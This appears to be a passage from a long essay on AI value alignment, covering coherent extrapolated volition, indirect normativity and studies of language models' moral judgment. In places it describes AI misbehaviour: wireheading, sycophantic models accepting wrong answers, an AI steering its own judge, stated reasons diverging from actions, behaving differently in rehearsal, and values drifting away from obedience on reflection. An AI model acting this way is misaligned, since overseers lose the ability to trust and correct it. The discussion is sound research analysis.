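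Armstrong answered that the number of possible goals is always enormous, but the number of acceptable ones isn't. Nothing in Filan's behaviour suggests that he cares about the blockchain, and if he secretly planned to become poor on a certain date, he would probably leave some sign of it. Many odd goals would also cancel out. For every goal that suddenly makes human life worthless, another makes it twice as valuable, so the average value stays the same.

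Filan asked how the AI would know that those two were equally likely. If it gave equal weight to valuing life as before and to valuing it in reverse, the average would be zero and it would care about nothing. Armstrong said this was the same problem scientists face when they assume the sun won't start rising in the west tomorrow for no reason. An AI could prefer simpler goals, as scientists prefer simpler theories. It could observe that people's other values don't suddenly reverse. It could also use what people say about their own values, since hardly anyone would want theirs to reverse when the blockchain got longer.

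These answers deal well with the blockchain. But Armstrong acknowledges that an AI can't infer people's values from their statements without assumptions about how the two are connected. The programmers supply such assumptions, sometimes without realising it. If they tell a filter that an article written as a list is probably clickbait, they have made a judgment about what is worth reading. He is willing to add judgments by hand if they work. For instance, he guessed that there was a 40 per cent chance of finding a formula that rules out wireheading, in which an AI seizes control of the measure of its own success.

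His answers also work best when the alternative goals are bizarre. An AI could use them to rule out every bizarre goal and still be left with the serious ones that philosophers argue about. "Protect contentment" and "protect self-direction", for example, are both simple, people say they want both, and neither involves a sudden reversal.

### Extrapolating among equals

Armstrong is encouraged that people already extend their values fairly well. A child learns that being good means doing as she is told, then discovers in adolescence that what is lawful isn't always good, and usually copes.

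One commenter doubted that this tells us much about a powerful AI. The child grows up among many people of roughly equal ability. She benefits from cooperating with them and sharing their values, and if she extends her own values in some monstrous direction, she will normally lose her influence before she can do much harm. Nobody knows how well people would do without those limits, though the historical record of absolute rulers isn't encouraging. Armstrong replied that he didn't put too much weight on human skill, except as something to investigate. If the skill depended on social conditions, researchers could ask whether to reproduce those conditions for an AI.

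That might mean several guards with different training, which argued with each other and with people and could be removed. They would correct some of one another's mistakes, though guards trained on the same examples might all share the worst mistakes. A single guard that answered to nobody would have to extend human values for thousands of years, and no human has ever done that well under such conditions.

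People also extend their values in different directions, and Armstrong's critics asked whose method the AI would follow. He said the company would first try to satisfy one person and then generalise. To combine many people's goals, he would put them on a reasonable common scale and add them up. Another researcher thought this step was the fragile part of the plan, and suspected that the same conflicts would appear within a single person, whose values don't all fit together either. The Croatian communist is an example, since he had no obvious way to keep all his old commitments.

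## Coherent extrapolated volition and other idealised judges

An older proposal would let a wiser version of the Croatian choose between his two loyalties. Engineers would describe a procedure to the AI, such as a person thinking for centuries with all the facts, and define the good as whatever that procedure would produce. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Tarleton (2010) recommended this over programming any particular moral theory into a machine. If it works, premise 5 of the argument about lock-in matters much less, because the AI could aim at the right answer without already knowing it.

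### Fred and the two boxes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), from which Tarleton took his title, begins with a man called Fred who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is A but his "volition" is B, because he would ask for B if he knew where the diamond was.

If Fred were a hunter-gatherer who had never heard of computers, it would be much harder to say what he would want an AI's code to contain. He would need years of education and answers to moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask. Different courses of study would turn him into different people, and he might not recognise himself in any of them.

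Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this kind of question to everyone alive. The question is what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The third condition covers cases like Fred's wish to kill Steve. He says he wants to protect others, but he really hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so the killing isn't part of his volition. The last condition accounts for the effect people have on each other as they grow up. Arbital later described the changes as more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge and self-control.

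Yudkowsky named three things that make an extrapolation less trustworthy:

- Spread: the result is unpredictable. The AI can say only that Fred has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- Muddle: the result contradicts itself. Fred won't want the banana if he gets it, and will complain if he doesn't.
- Distance: the result is hard to explain to the present Fred. At a long distance he would find it incomprehensible.

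The AI acts where people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly and leaves the options open where they diverge. It weighs how strong and clear a wish is, as well as how many people share it, so a weak, muddled preference among 60 per cent of people can lose to a strong, clear one among 10 per cent. Nearly everyone would agree that they don't want an AI to turn them into paperclips, but they might never agree about pizza toppings. Under Arbital's proposal, the AI would therefore prevent the paperclips and let people choose their toppings. If a method found no agreement even about paperclips, the fault on Arbital's view would lie in the method.

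Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive today could understand. The AI shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists. He soon had doubts about building such rules into the first version, because requiring broad agreement could make the programmers' mistakes hard to undo. He was more certain that a young AI should not guess. It should call a programmer or shut down safely if spread and muddle are too great.

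### A definition nobody can compute

Bostrom's name for the general approach is "indirect normativity". Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to state such a goal precisely. As *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes his proposal, engineers make a mathematical model of one human brain and specify an environment in which it would spend centuries thinking about the good. The AI's goal is whatever scoring formula the brain comes up with. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives the idea in one line:

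*U*(*w*) = how good I would judge the world *w* to be, after an idealised process of reflection

The AI would then choose the action with the highest expected *U*. Christiano claimed that, as far as he knew, this was the first precisely stated goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He didn't think it was an adequate way to control an AI.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares *U* with the number of primes below 2^(2^100). That number is easy to define, but nobody could count the primes, since even the upper limit has about 4 × 10^29 digits. Mathematicians can still estimate it, because the prime number theorem implies that roughly one in every 9 × 10^29 numbers below the limit is prime. A limited AI would need a similar way to estimate *U*, but no theorem connects people's present opinions with the ones they would hold after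 a thousand years of thought.

The AI might still manage a rough estimate. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that was 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree to some proposition after extrapolation. He thought a whole population might be easier to predict than one person, much as an insurer can forecast how many customers will die next year without knowing which ones. The AI could also set bounds on *U*. It could be confident that hardly anyone would come to want a world of paperclips without knowing the exact value of *U* for that world. But the bounds for a society of engineered contentment might range from wonderful to terrible.

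Better estimates need better models of people. Yudkowsky imagined modelling each person's mind in as much detail as necessary, but the makers of a limited AI may have barred it from modelling human minds in detail. The restriction also has a moral reason, which is that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be a person. Yudkowsky worried that using only models that can't feel could bias the AI's results, particularly on the question of which models can feel.

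An AI might influence its own judge. In the discussion under *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, a commenter pointed out that the imagined person might think about how the AI would respond to each possible answer. An AI that foresaw this could have a reason to respond in a way that led the person to set an easy goal. Another participant answered that the reflection should take no input from the AI and shouldn't simulate it. The people reflecting might later lift that rule, once they knew how to do so safely.

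### Two judges who disagree

Suppose technicians ask the guard to let them engineer everyone into contentment, and the guard has two reasonable ideas of an ideal judge. One is humanity after a thousand years of debate with all the facts. The other is the same, except that everyone also spends a year under the treatment, since nobody fully knows what it is like without trying it. The guard can't run either procedure, so it estimates their verdicts. With invented scores, where zero means leaving things as they are:

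| Option | Debate only | Debate and a year of treatment | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alter everyone permanently | −80 | 90 | 5 | −80 |
| Let volunteers try a version that wears off | 20 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Ban the treatment forever | 10 | −60 | −25 | −60 |

A cautious AI would allow the trials and refuse the other two options. It would reach this decision whether it compared the averages or the worst scores, without having to know which judge was right.

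The two methods can disagree. If the second judge gave permanent alteration a score above 140, the average would favour it, even though the first judge disliked it as much as before. Nobody has shown that the judges use the same scale, so the higher score might mean very little. Comparing the worst scores avoids this problem, but it lets any judge on the list block a proposal by giving it a low enough score. The guard's makers would have to decide which judges belonged on the list.

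The trials might not settle the matter either. A volunteer who still misses the treatment a year after it wears off may have learned something about happiness, or may simply crave the treatment. The AI can be cautious here only because a middle option exists. If each judge strongly rejected a different one of the two chip-factory sites, the AI could only stop and ask, and people would again have to decide for themselves.

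### Reflection that ends somewhere bad

Armstrong has criticised CEV mainly because the process that creates the idealised person seems vulnerable to "negative attractors", bad states it tends to fall into and stay in. Suppose Fred wishes he were more consistent. He drops one sympathy that conflicts with his principles, and the new Fred, pleased with the result, drops another. After a thousand steps, Fred is perfectly consistent and cares about nobody. Fred approved of every step, so none would have looked like a mistake. Armstrong thinks Yudkowsky's more recent version of CEV has less of this problem.

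A questioner in the discussion of *25 Min Talk on Metaethical AI with Questions from Stuart* suggested that many people may want to protect their moral views from further reflection. Coherent extrapolated volition is supposed to extrapolate people as they would wish, but it is unclear whether the AI should respect a believer's wish that no argument ever shake his faith.

Yudkowsky considered a safeguard he called the Last Judge, one tolerant, broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But he also pointed out that an American from 1800 would be a poor judge of the year 2000, since even most abolitionists in 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He expected any good future to contain something that horrifies people today. A Last Judge would therefore have to distinguish moral progress from moral disaster, a skill the procedure was supposed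 to make unnecessary. Arbital illustrates the same dilemma with ancient Greeks. If they look at the result, they may cancel it because it contains no glorious deaths in battle, but if they don't look, a programming error may turn their world into paperclips.

Looking also tempts the programmers to keep trying until they get a future they like. Yudkowsky would allow them about three attempts. Arbital warns that after a dozen attempts, the definition that passed would probably be the first whose remaining faults were all hidden.

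One critic of indirect normativity concluded more generally that the output of an ideal reflection can't be what "good" means. People can already describe how such a reflection might go wrong, for instance if the simulated thinkers became twisted in their strange surroundings, and anyone who calls that result a failure is judging it by some other standard. Yudkowsky would reply that CEV can rewrite itself, changing or shutting down if people would predictably object to the first version. This would correct many mistakes, but only if the first version is already good enough to predict the objection, and a Fred who no longer cares about anyone wouldn't object.

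### Who counts, and for how much

Yudkowsky admitted, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." The version described on Arbital would extrapolate the wishes of every living person, even small children and members of tribes who have never heard of AI. It leaves out animals and the dead. People could still include animals if they would want to after reflection, but including animals from the start might make an error permanent, because an animal's extrapolated wishes could be very strange.

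The same reasoning could justify extrapolating only the programmers, who could add everyone else later if that turned out to be right. Arbital's answer is partly political. Living people can object and withdraw their support, so "everyone alive" is an obvious group to agree on. A commenter under the article disagreed, noting that a rich person might demand weight in proportion to influence and a traditionalist might include everyone who ever lived. Equal weights would also reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, so they seem unlikely to keep those people from fighting over AI.

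Even with equal weights, the rules for combining wishes matter enormously. One idea is to have the extrapolated people bargain and, if they can't agree, to make one of them dictator at random. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky credited Thomas Cederborg with showing why this is dangerous. Suppose that 1 per cent of people truly want to create hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For the other 99 per cent, failing to agree is worth at best:

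0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

An empty universe, worth 0, would be better, so the 99 per cent would be better off giving up the entire future than letting the talks fail. Yudkowsky agreed that nobody should bargain from this starting point. He added that anyone who might miss the problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliable enough to implement CEV.

A selfish majority is a different danger. Suppose 90 per cent of people, even after reflection, would make it legal to own artificial people and hurt them. Arbital suggests several stages:

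1. The AI extrapolates everyone.
2. It extrapolates the project's contributors separately, and they may only approve or reject the result.
3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out whatever parts of people would ignore others' welfare if they had unchecked power.
4. The contributors vote again, and if they still say no, the AI shuts down.

This gives the builders a veto but not the power to choose the future. It protects the artificial people only if the contributors are kinder than the majority.

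### If reflection doesn't bring people together

How much CEV can act on depends on how far people would agree. Carlsmith calls strong convergence a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines around San Francisco that share track for several stops and then split towards opposite ends of the map. Nearly every system condemns stealing from the poor. A utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible and one who wants only to end suffering could be alike in almost every way. But with enough power, the first would fill the universe with bliss and the second would empty it.

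Yudkowsky has warned that a future without boredom, or without contact with reality, could lose almost all its value. Carlsmith has friends who would be happy with such a future. If a small error in an AI's values would be disastrous when the AI optimises hard enough, he asks, why wouldn't the differences between people be disastrous too? People's bodies, genes and much of their upbringing are similar, but nobody has shown that this is enough to prevent disaster. Carlsmith still thinks a great many people would create a far better future than one full of paperclips, and he doesn't conclude that most would be terrible rulers. He also thinks people should be wary of judging one another by what they would do with the entire universe.

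CEV could still work despite a good deal of disagreement, because it acts only where people's wishes agree. But the less people agree, the more it resembles a coarse veto that leaves them free to choose everything else. Such a veto would still stop an AI from turning everyone into paperclips, though it would do little about engineered contentment if half of humanity wanted it after reflection.

People who never agree might still trade with each other. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that society will reach a near-best future by default, but they suggest it could if some people have the right view and can strike a bargain with the rest. They compare this to a voyage in which the ship can send out smaller boats, so not everyone has to reach the island.

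Suppose two groups each control half of the nearby stars and half of the distant ones. For the first group, 90 per cent of what matters is nearby. The second wants as many happy lives as possible, wherever they are, and the nearby stars hold only 1 per cent of the resources. Without trade, each group gets 50 per cent of what it wants. If the first group takes all the nearby stars and the second takes all the distant ones, the first gets 90 per cent and the second gets 99 per cent.

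A guard could enforce this bargain without judging either group's values, because nobody had to decide which group was right. Its job would be harder if the first group couldn't bear what the second did with its stars, or if the second threatened to fill them with suffering unless it got more. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat threats as a separate problem. To enforce fair bargains and refuse extorted ones, the guard would need some view of what each side may do when talks fail, and the random dictator went wrong on the same point.

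### Extrapolating people and extrapolating concepts

When Armstrong announced his company, a reader asked what was new, since extrapolating human values seemed to be the definition of CEV. Armstrong replied that CEV extrapolates the person, so the AI works out what an idealised Fred would be like and gets Fred's values from that. Value extrapolation starts from concepts instead, and an AI could begin extending those without knowing that humans exist.

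An AI that used CEV would judge engineered contentment by what Fred would think of it after long reflection, not by whether it still fits the AI's own idea of a good life. The first method may fail because Fred makes mistakes as he reflects. With the second, the AI may be unable to reach a verdict because its idea of a good life splits into conflicting versions.

Armstrong also argues that CEV needs a solution to symbol grounding, the problem of connecting an AI's internal symbols to things in the world. Before an AI can improve Fred, it has to identify him and know what would count as him learning something. Value extrapolation might help with this, and an idealised Fred might choose between two concepts after a split. The methods could therefore work together, though a mistake in value extrapolation could then cause mistakes in CEV.

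### Why CEV would have to wait

Arbital gives several reasons for not trying CEV with a first AI. The job is open-ended, so it loses the safety advantages of a bounded task. The goal also refers to itself, since people's wishes help determine how the AI should interpret their wishes. Even a phrase like "know more" is complicated and involves value judgments. The builders might first need to build a system that can learn goals, then teach it to do what they know they mean, and then ask it to carry out CEV. Getting all of this right the first time seems improbable, and Arbital calls a limited AI the wiser choice if AGI is 20 years away or less.

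In the two-stage strategy, people could therefore agree to attempt CEV once the immediate danger is over. They might find agreement easier before anyone knows the result, just as two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron can agree on how to measure it. The guard could then check whether the builders of the second AI kept to the agreement by counting the people they included and the attempts they made. It would have much more trouble judging whether the extrapolated people had learned more or had merely come to believe what the builders wanted.

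## What current language models can and cannot recognise

Researchers have tested how well language models answer moral questions. Their results bear on premise 5 of the argument about lock-in, that a limited AI lacks the knowledge of real values it would need to tell a good future from a terrible one. Shah gave an early reason to doubt this premise when he remarked that GPT-3 already knew a great deal about human values.

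Experiments on the models that followed GPT-3 partly support him. People are more willing to save five lives by diverting a runaway trolley than by pushing someone into its path. In *A moral Turing test*, two versions of GPT-3.5 showed the same kind of difference. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, found that models choosing whom a driverless car should spare broadly shared people's preferences for humans over pets and for saving more lives, but tended to be more uncompromising. *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* found that early ChatGPT argued both for and against sacrificing one person to save five when only the wording of the question changed.

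### Familiar cases

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 short cases from ETHICS, a widely used set of moral questions. Depending on the case, the task is to judge whether an act is wrong, whether an excuse is reasonable, whether someone deserves what they expect, which of two outcomes is better, or whether a person has shown a trait such as courage. Three people and several models judged each case. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each agreed with the majority of the three people 88 to 89 per cent of the time.

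The people agreed with one another about 88 per cent of the time, and the models disagreed with them about everyday morality roughly as often as they disagreed among themselves. The comparison slightly favours the models, because a majority is easier to match than an individual. Even so, premise 5 would probably be false if it were a claim about everyday moral matters such as broken promises and poor excuses.

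Machidon and colleagues also had people and models choose the reasons for their verdicts from a fixed list. When judges could choose several principles, such as harm or honesty, the researchers scored the agreement between two judges by dividing the number of principles both chose by the number at least one of them chose, so complete agreement scores 1. When judges could choose only one reason, the score is how often they chose the same one.

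| Reasons compared | Two people | Two frontier models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles behind everyday wrongs | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Principles behind duties and excuses | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| Why an excuse succeeds or fails | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |
| Why a treatment is fair or unfair | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

The models' reasons differed from people's, but people also differed a good deal among themselves. The models were much more alike, so adding more guards is less likely to correct one guard's mistakes.

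The verdicts also show clearly that the three frontier models, though made by different companies, are not independent judges. If they had departed from the majority independently, any two of them would have agreed about 80 per cent of the time, but they agreed 91 per cent of the time. When one model departed from the majority, another did too in roughly 60 per cent of cases, instead of the 11 per cent that independence would imply. Some of these shared departures may be cases where the people split two to one and the models reasonably sided with the minority.

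### Cases that divide people

Noticing that a case has no clear answer looked like one of the more achievable tasks for a limited AI. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this, using 1,618 dilemmas from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. To make it harder for models to recall the original discussions, the researchers had a model rewrite each post and kept only the versions it no longer recognised as coming from the forum.

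They then compared the share of people who called the behaviour acceptable with the share of a model's answers that did so, asking the model once for every human judgment. When nearly everyone on the forum agreed, the models did well. When people were almost evenly split, the shares for GPT models differed from the human ones by about 34 percentage points on average. If people were split exactly in half, a gap of that size would mean the model gave one verdict 84 per cent of the time. A panel of different models did only slightly better, with a gap of about 30 points.

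This doesn't prove that the models failed to notice the disagreement. A person who knows that a question is controversial may still give the same answer every time, and the models might have done better if asked to estimate how people would split. But a guard that gave confident verdicts on divisive cases would be dangerous unless it also reported the disagreement.

The models also drew on fewer values. Ten values accounted for 81.6 per cent of those they mentioned, compared with 35.2 per cent for people's ten most common values. Autonomy alone made up 22.3 per cent of the models' mentions and 5.5 per cent of people's. That emphasis might help a guard object to engineered contentment, but it might also make the guard unfair to a community whose members care more about duty or tradition.

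Russo and colleagues narrowed the gap by prompting the models with values that people often raise about the topic, which improved alignment by 64.3 per cent. So some of the problem seems to lie in how models normally answer, which better instructions can correct. But the researchers learned which values to supply from thousands of human comments, and there are no such comments from people who have lived in a society of imperfect copies.

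### The same question in other words

A good judge should give the same verdict however someone phrases the question. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* reports three studies that compared models with groups of 285, 474 and 491 people. When a dilemma set the greater good against a moral rule, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Most of them also leaned towards answering "no". Such a model might answer "no" both when asked whether a doctor should break a patient's confidence and when asked whether she should keep it. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that both biases also appeared in everyday dilemmas, where the human participants showed neither.

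A guard with the second bias would refuse whether it was asked to permit engineered contentment or to block it, so its effect would depend on which question its makers had built it to answer. The bias towards inaction would be worse, because the technicians will go ahead if the guard does nothing.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' choices. They concluded that earlier findings about the moral judgments of language models were untenable because the presentation of the options had distorted them.

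Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put an irrelevant picture or story, such as one about a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, before a moral question. They tested small models from three families and the larger GPT-4.1. In the most extreme result, unpleasant stories made Llama 3.2 3B over 30 per cent less likely on average to choose an obviously better option, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run. Many of the comparisons for GPT-4.1 showed no significant effect, so more capable models may be considerably less affected by such distractions.

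People aren't entirely consistent either. Some experiments suggest that they are more helpful when they can smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, although critics have questioned such findings. A guard could therefore have this weakness and still be as reliable as a person on an ordinary day. Unlike a person, however, the guard could be copied, and a faction could test thousands of introductions on the copy, then submit its proposal with the one that worked best.

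Users can also press a model to agree with them. Harris and colleagues trained models to please users, and those models accepted wrong answers even to simple sums. Someone else can catch that kind of error by redoing the sum, but no calculation could show that a model was wrong to give in to a user who insisted that contentment is all that matters.

### Marking the reasoning

A model can also reach an acceptable verdict through poor reasoning, and then fail when the case changes. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) argues that tests of the final verdict cannot detect this. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) divides moral competence into five abilities: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, judging how important they are, giving reasons for them, combining them into a coherent judgment, and recognising when more information is needed. It criticises most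 tests for giving the model a tidy story with the moral features already highlighted. A guard would have to find those features itself, in proposals that might be written to hide them.

*MoReBench* (2025) is the largest of these attempts to grade reasoning. Fifty-three people trained in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. Each criterion describes something a good analysis should include or avoid, and is weighted by importance. In a dilemma about AI chess tutors, for example, one model failed to mention that players who relied on a tutor might stop thinking for themselves and do worse in tournaments.

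The marking does not depend on which side the model takes. When experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas, the two sets scored almost the same (0.53 and 0.55). In the reasoning they produced before their final answers, the models met 81 per cent of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice, but only 48 per cent of those for weighing considerations against each other. Scores in mathematics and programming did not predict scores on the dilemmas. This suggests that an AI able to design a secure chip factory might be no better than others at judging the factory's consequences.

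The 48 per cent figure may be inaccurate. The researchers used another language model to do the marking, and it sometimes disagreed with the human experts. For models whose makers keep the full reasoning private, it often had only a summary to mark, which would leave out some good points.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, raise the more basic objection that the philosophers had listed what mattered in each case while the models had written essays, and nobody puts every relevant point in an essay. When Zhu and Lazar had models write lists too, those by three leading models covered 84 to 89 per cent of the philosophers' points, compared with 68 to 72 per cent for the same models' essays. The models also added many points the philosophers had left out, though a large share of these concerned how to reason about the case, such as separating facts from assumptions.

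They then argued that many of the philosophers' criteria were too specific, for example because they required two things at once or gave credit for only one line of argument. They had one model rewrite the criteria that broke the benchmark's own rule against this, and another model review the changes. The rewrite altered 44 per cent of the criteria and raised the average score from 70.9 to 89.3.

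The comparison of lists is persuasive, and it supports Shah's remark about knowledge. The higher scores on the rewritten test are less impressive. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 on it, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. The rewritten criteria may be too easy to reveal a difference between the models, though small models may also reason about ethics nearly as well as large ones. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that no human took the same test, so nobody knows what a good human score would be. They also say that marking separate points cannot fully show whether a recommendation follows from the argument for it.

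Llama 3.2 3B shows that a model can list most of the relevant considerations and still judge unreliably. In Zhu and Lazar's study, its lists covered 81 per cent of the philosophers' points. In Shaw and colleagues' study, the same model became much less likely to make the better choice after an unpleasant story. A guard like this could write a thorough report on the dangers of engineered contentment and then approve it because of something irrelevant it had read.

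### Who could write the answer key?

LaCroix and Luccioni, a philosopher and an AI researcher, argued in 2025 that no benchmark can establish whether an AI's decisions are morally correct. A benchmark is a set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring them. Even simple benchmarks contain mistakes. LaCroix and Luccioni cite an estimate that an average of 3.3 per cent of items are mislabelled in several widely used datasets, including the image collection ImageNet. But someone who finds a cat labelled as a dog can correct the label, because people agree about what a cat is.

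Moral dilemmas have no agreed answers. A utilitarian would both divert the trolley and push the man, since five deaths are worse than one. A follower of Kant would at least refuse to push him, because that uses a person merely as a means. Philosophers invented these cases to show where such theories conflict. A researcher who marks one answer as correct has taken a side, and has usually also assumed that there is an objective moral truth. LaCroix and Luccioni would prefer researchers to test whether an AI follows certain values, and to state which values these are and whose.

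Their argument seems right about certifying a guard, because a perfect score on today's tests could mean that a model shares mistakes nobody has noticed yet.

But researchers can measure agreement and stability without claiming to know the moral truth. Machidon and colleagues treat the majority verdict only as a point of comparison. Researchers can also detect some mistakes through inconsistency. If a guard's answer changes from "people ought to allow this proposal" to "people ought not to allow it" when someone rewords the question, at least one answer must be wrong. Passing such a test proves much less than failing it, because a fanatic can also give consistent answers.

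*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes to measure whether a model meets certain structural conditions for moral competence before anyone decides which values it should have. This avoids using human verdicts as the standard. It also means a model could pass and still have terrible values, so a guard's makers would need to test both its competence and its values.

### Nine centuries of moral change

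A guard for the long reflection has to judge values that its makers never held. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) created a way to study this in *ProgressGym*, using nine centuries of historical texts and 18 language models based on them. They worried that AI systems trained on present values would reinforce those values and help lock in moral mistakes. Their framework sets three tasks: following values as they change, predicting moral progress before it happens, and managing how people and AI influence each other's values over time.

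A modern model's training data includes the conclusions of abolitionists, which it can repeat when researchers ask whether slavery is wrong. A model trained only on texts written up to 1700 would be a more useful test. If it could pick out the arguments that later persuaded people to abolish slavery, it would have done something close to what the guard must do.

Even if a model predicted every change in values correctly, that would not show it could tell whether the changes were improvements. If a later century had restored slavery and praised it, a model would have scored well on a test of prediction alone by foreseeing that. Researchers have to use their own values to call a change progress, and the guard may one day need to question those values. Nine centuries also contain only eight steps from one century to the next, which is little evidence for a guard that might serve for a hundred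 centuries. For much of that time, few of the people who suffered most could write down what they thought.

None of the studies described here was designed to test how models compare whole societies or futures. They mostly concern what one person should do about a promise, a patient or a quarrel. Researchers could adapt their methods, for instance by describing the free society, engineered contentment and the vast population in different words and in a different order, and checking whether a model's ranking changed. Nobody should use a model as a guard if its ranking changes in this test. Researchers would still have to judge whether a stable ranking was a good one.

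### Knowing and acting

A model that ranked the three futures well might still not act on its ranking. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined 13 models using a scale of moral development whose highest stages involve appeals to universal principles. The models overwhelmingly used the language of those stages, regardless of model size or prompt, although few adults usually reason at that level. Some models chose actions that didn't match the justifications they gave.

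This may be because the training text contains far more fine moral language than examples of people living up to it, or because training rewards answers that sound principled. The study proposes a direct test, using cases where the most impressive-sounding justification supports the wrong action. A model that only imitates moral talk should behave differently in these cases from one whose reasons guide its choices. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* describes a similar concern, which Haas and colleagues call the "facsimile problem", that a model may copy the form of moral reasoning without having stable commitments.

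A model's private reasoning may not settle the question either. In *MoReBench*, models that scored well on their reasoning did not reliably score well on their final answers. The relationship was weak before correcting for length and moderate afterwards. With so few models, even the moderate result could have been due to chance. Machidon and colleagues similarly treat a model's stated reasons as something people can inspect and challenge, not as proof of what caused its verdict.

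So even if premise 5 of the lock-in argument is false, the guard could still fail. It might correctly identify why people would object to a proposal and approve it anyway, because its training had rewarded approval. Engineers can look for this failure in small decisions by comparing what a model recommends with what it does when it has the power to act. They cannot rehearse a permanent decision about the future in the same way, and a capable model might distinguish a rehearsal from the real decision.

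### Commitments that change on reflection

All these tests measure a model as it is now. One alignment researcher has argued that an AI able to manage long projects might change its own commitments by thinking about them:

1. To finish a long project, an AI must notice when an approach isn't working and return to its larger goal. A mathematician does this when she abandons one proof and tries another.
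2. The skill is useful in almost every task, so the AI will probably learn it as a general habit.
3. It may then apply the habit to its deepest commitments, and ask whether obeying people is really the best thing to do.
4. Those commitments are likely to be a collection of rules that sometimes conflict. When the AI resolves the conflicts, its values may change drastically.

People do something similar with the trolley problem. Many would divert the trolley but not push a man in front of it, and then struggle to say why the difference matters. Some resolve the conflict with a simple principle, which leads to surprising conclusions about unrelated cases. The researcher imagined giving GPT-4 a thousand cases in which being helpful, honest and harmless seemed to conflict, and asking it to work out a stable set of values. It would probably have refused to choose in many of them. If someone could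 make it choose every time, the researcher expected the resulting values to be hard to predict and far from what its makers wanted.

The researcher was openly unsure about this argument, partly because all four steps have to hold. If each independently had an 80 per cent chance of being right, the whole argument would have only a 41 per cent chance. People are also a counterexample, since many complete long and difficult projects without ever reconsidering what they value. The researcher therefore proposed testing each step by measuring whether models that get better at long tasks also get better at stepping back, whether the habit spreads to new subjects, and whether engineers can keep it from extending to a model's values without making the model less useful.

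Preventing a guard from reflecting would keep its commitments stable but also preserve its makers' mistakes. If its makers let it reflect, they need some reason to think it will end up with commitments that people would also want.

Researchers disagree about how likely that is. In one online discussion, a participant guessed that if everyone had a single day to think, Claude Opus 4's view of where the world should be heading would be closer to a fellow researcher's than most people's views would be. After something more like a long reflection, the participant expected most people's views to be closer than the model's, because humans share feelings that the model lacks and might keep returning to them. They gave this only a 70 per cent probability. People's feelings may differ more than they appear to, and where someone ends up may depend on where they start.
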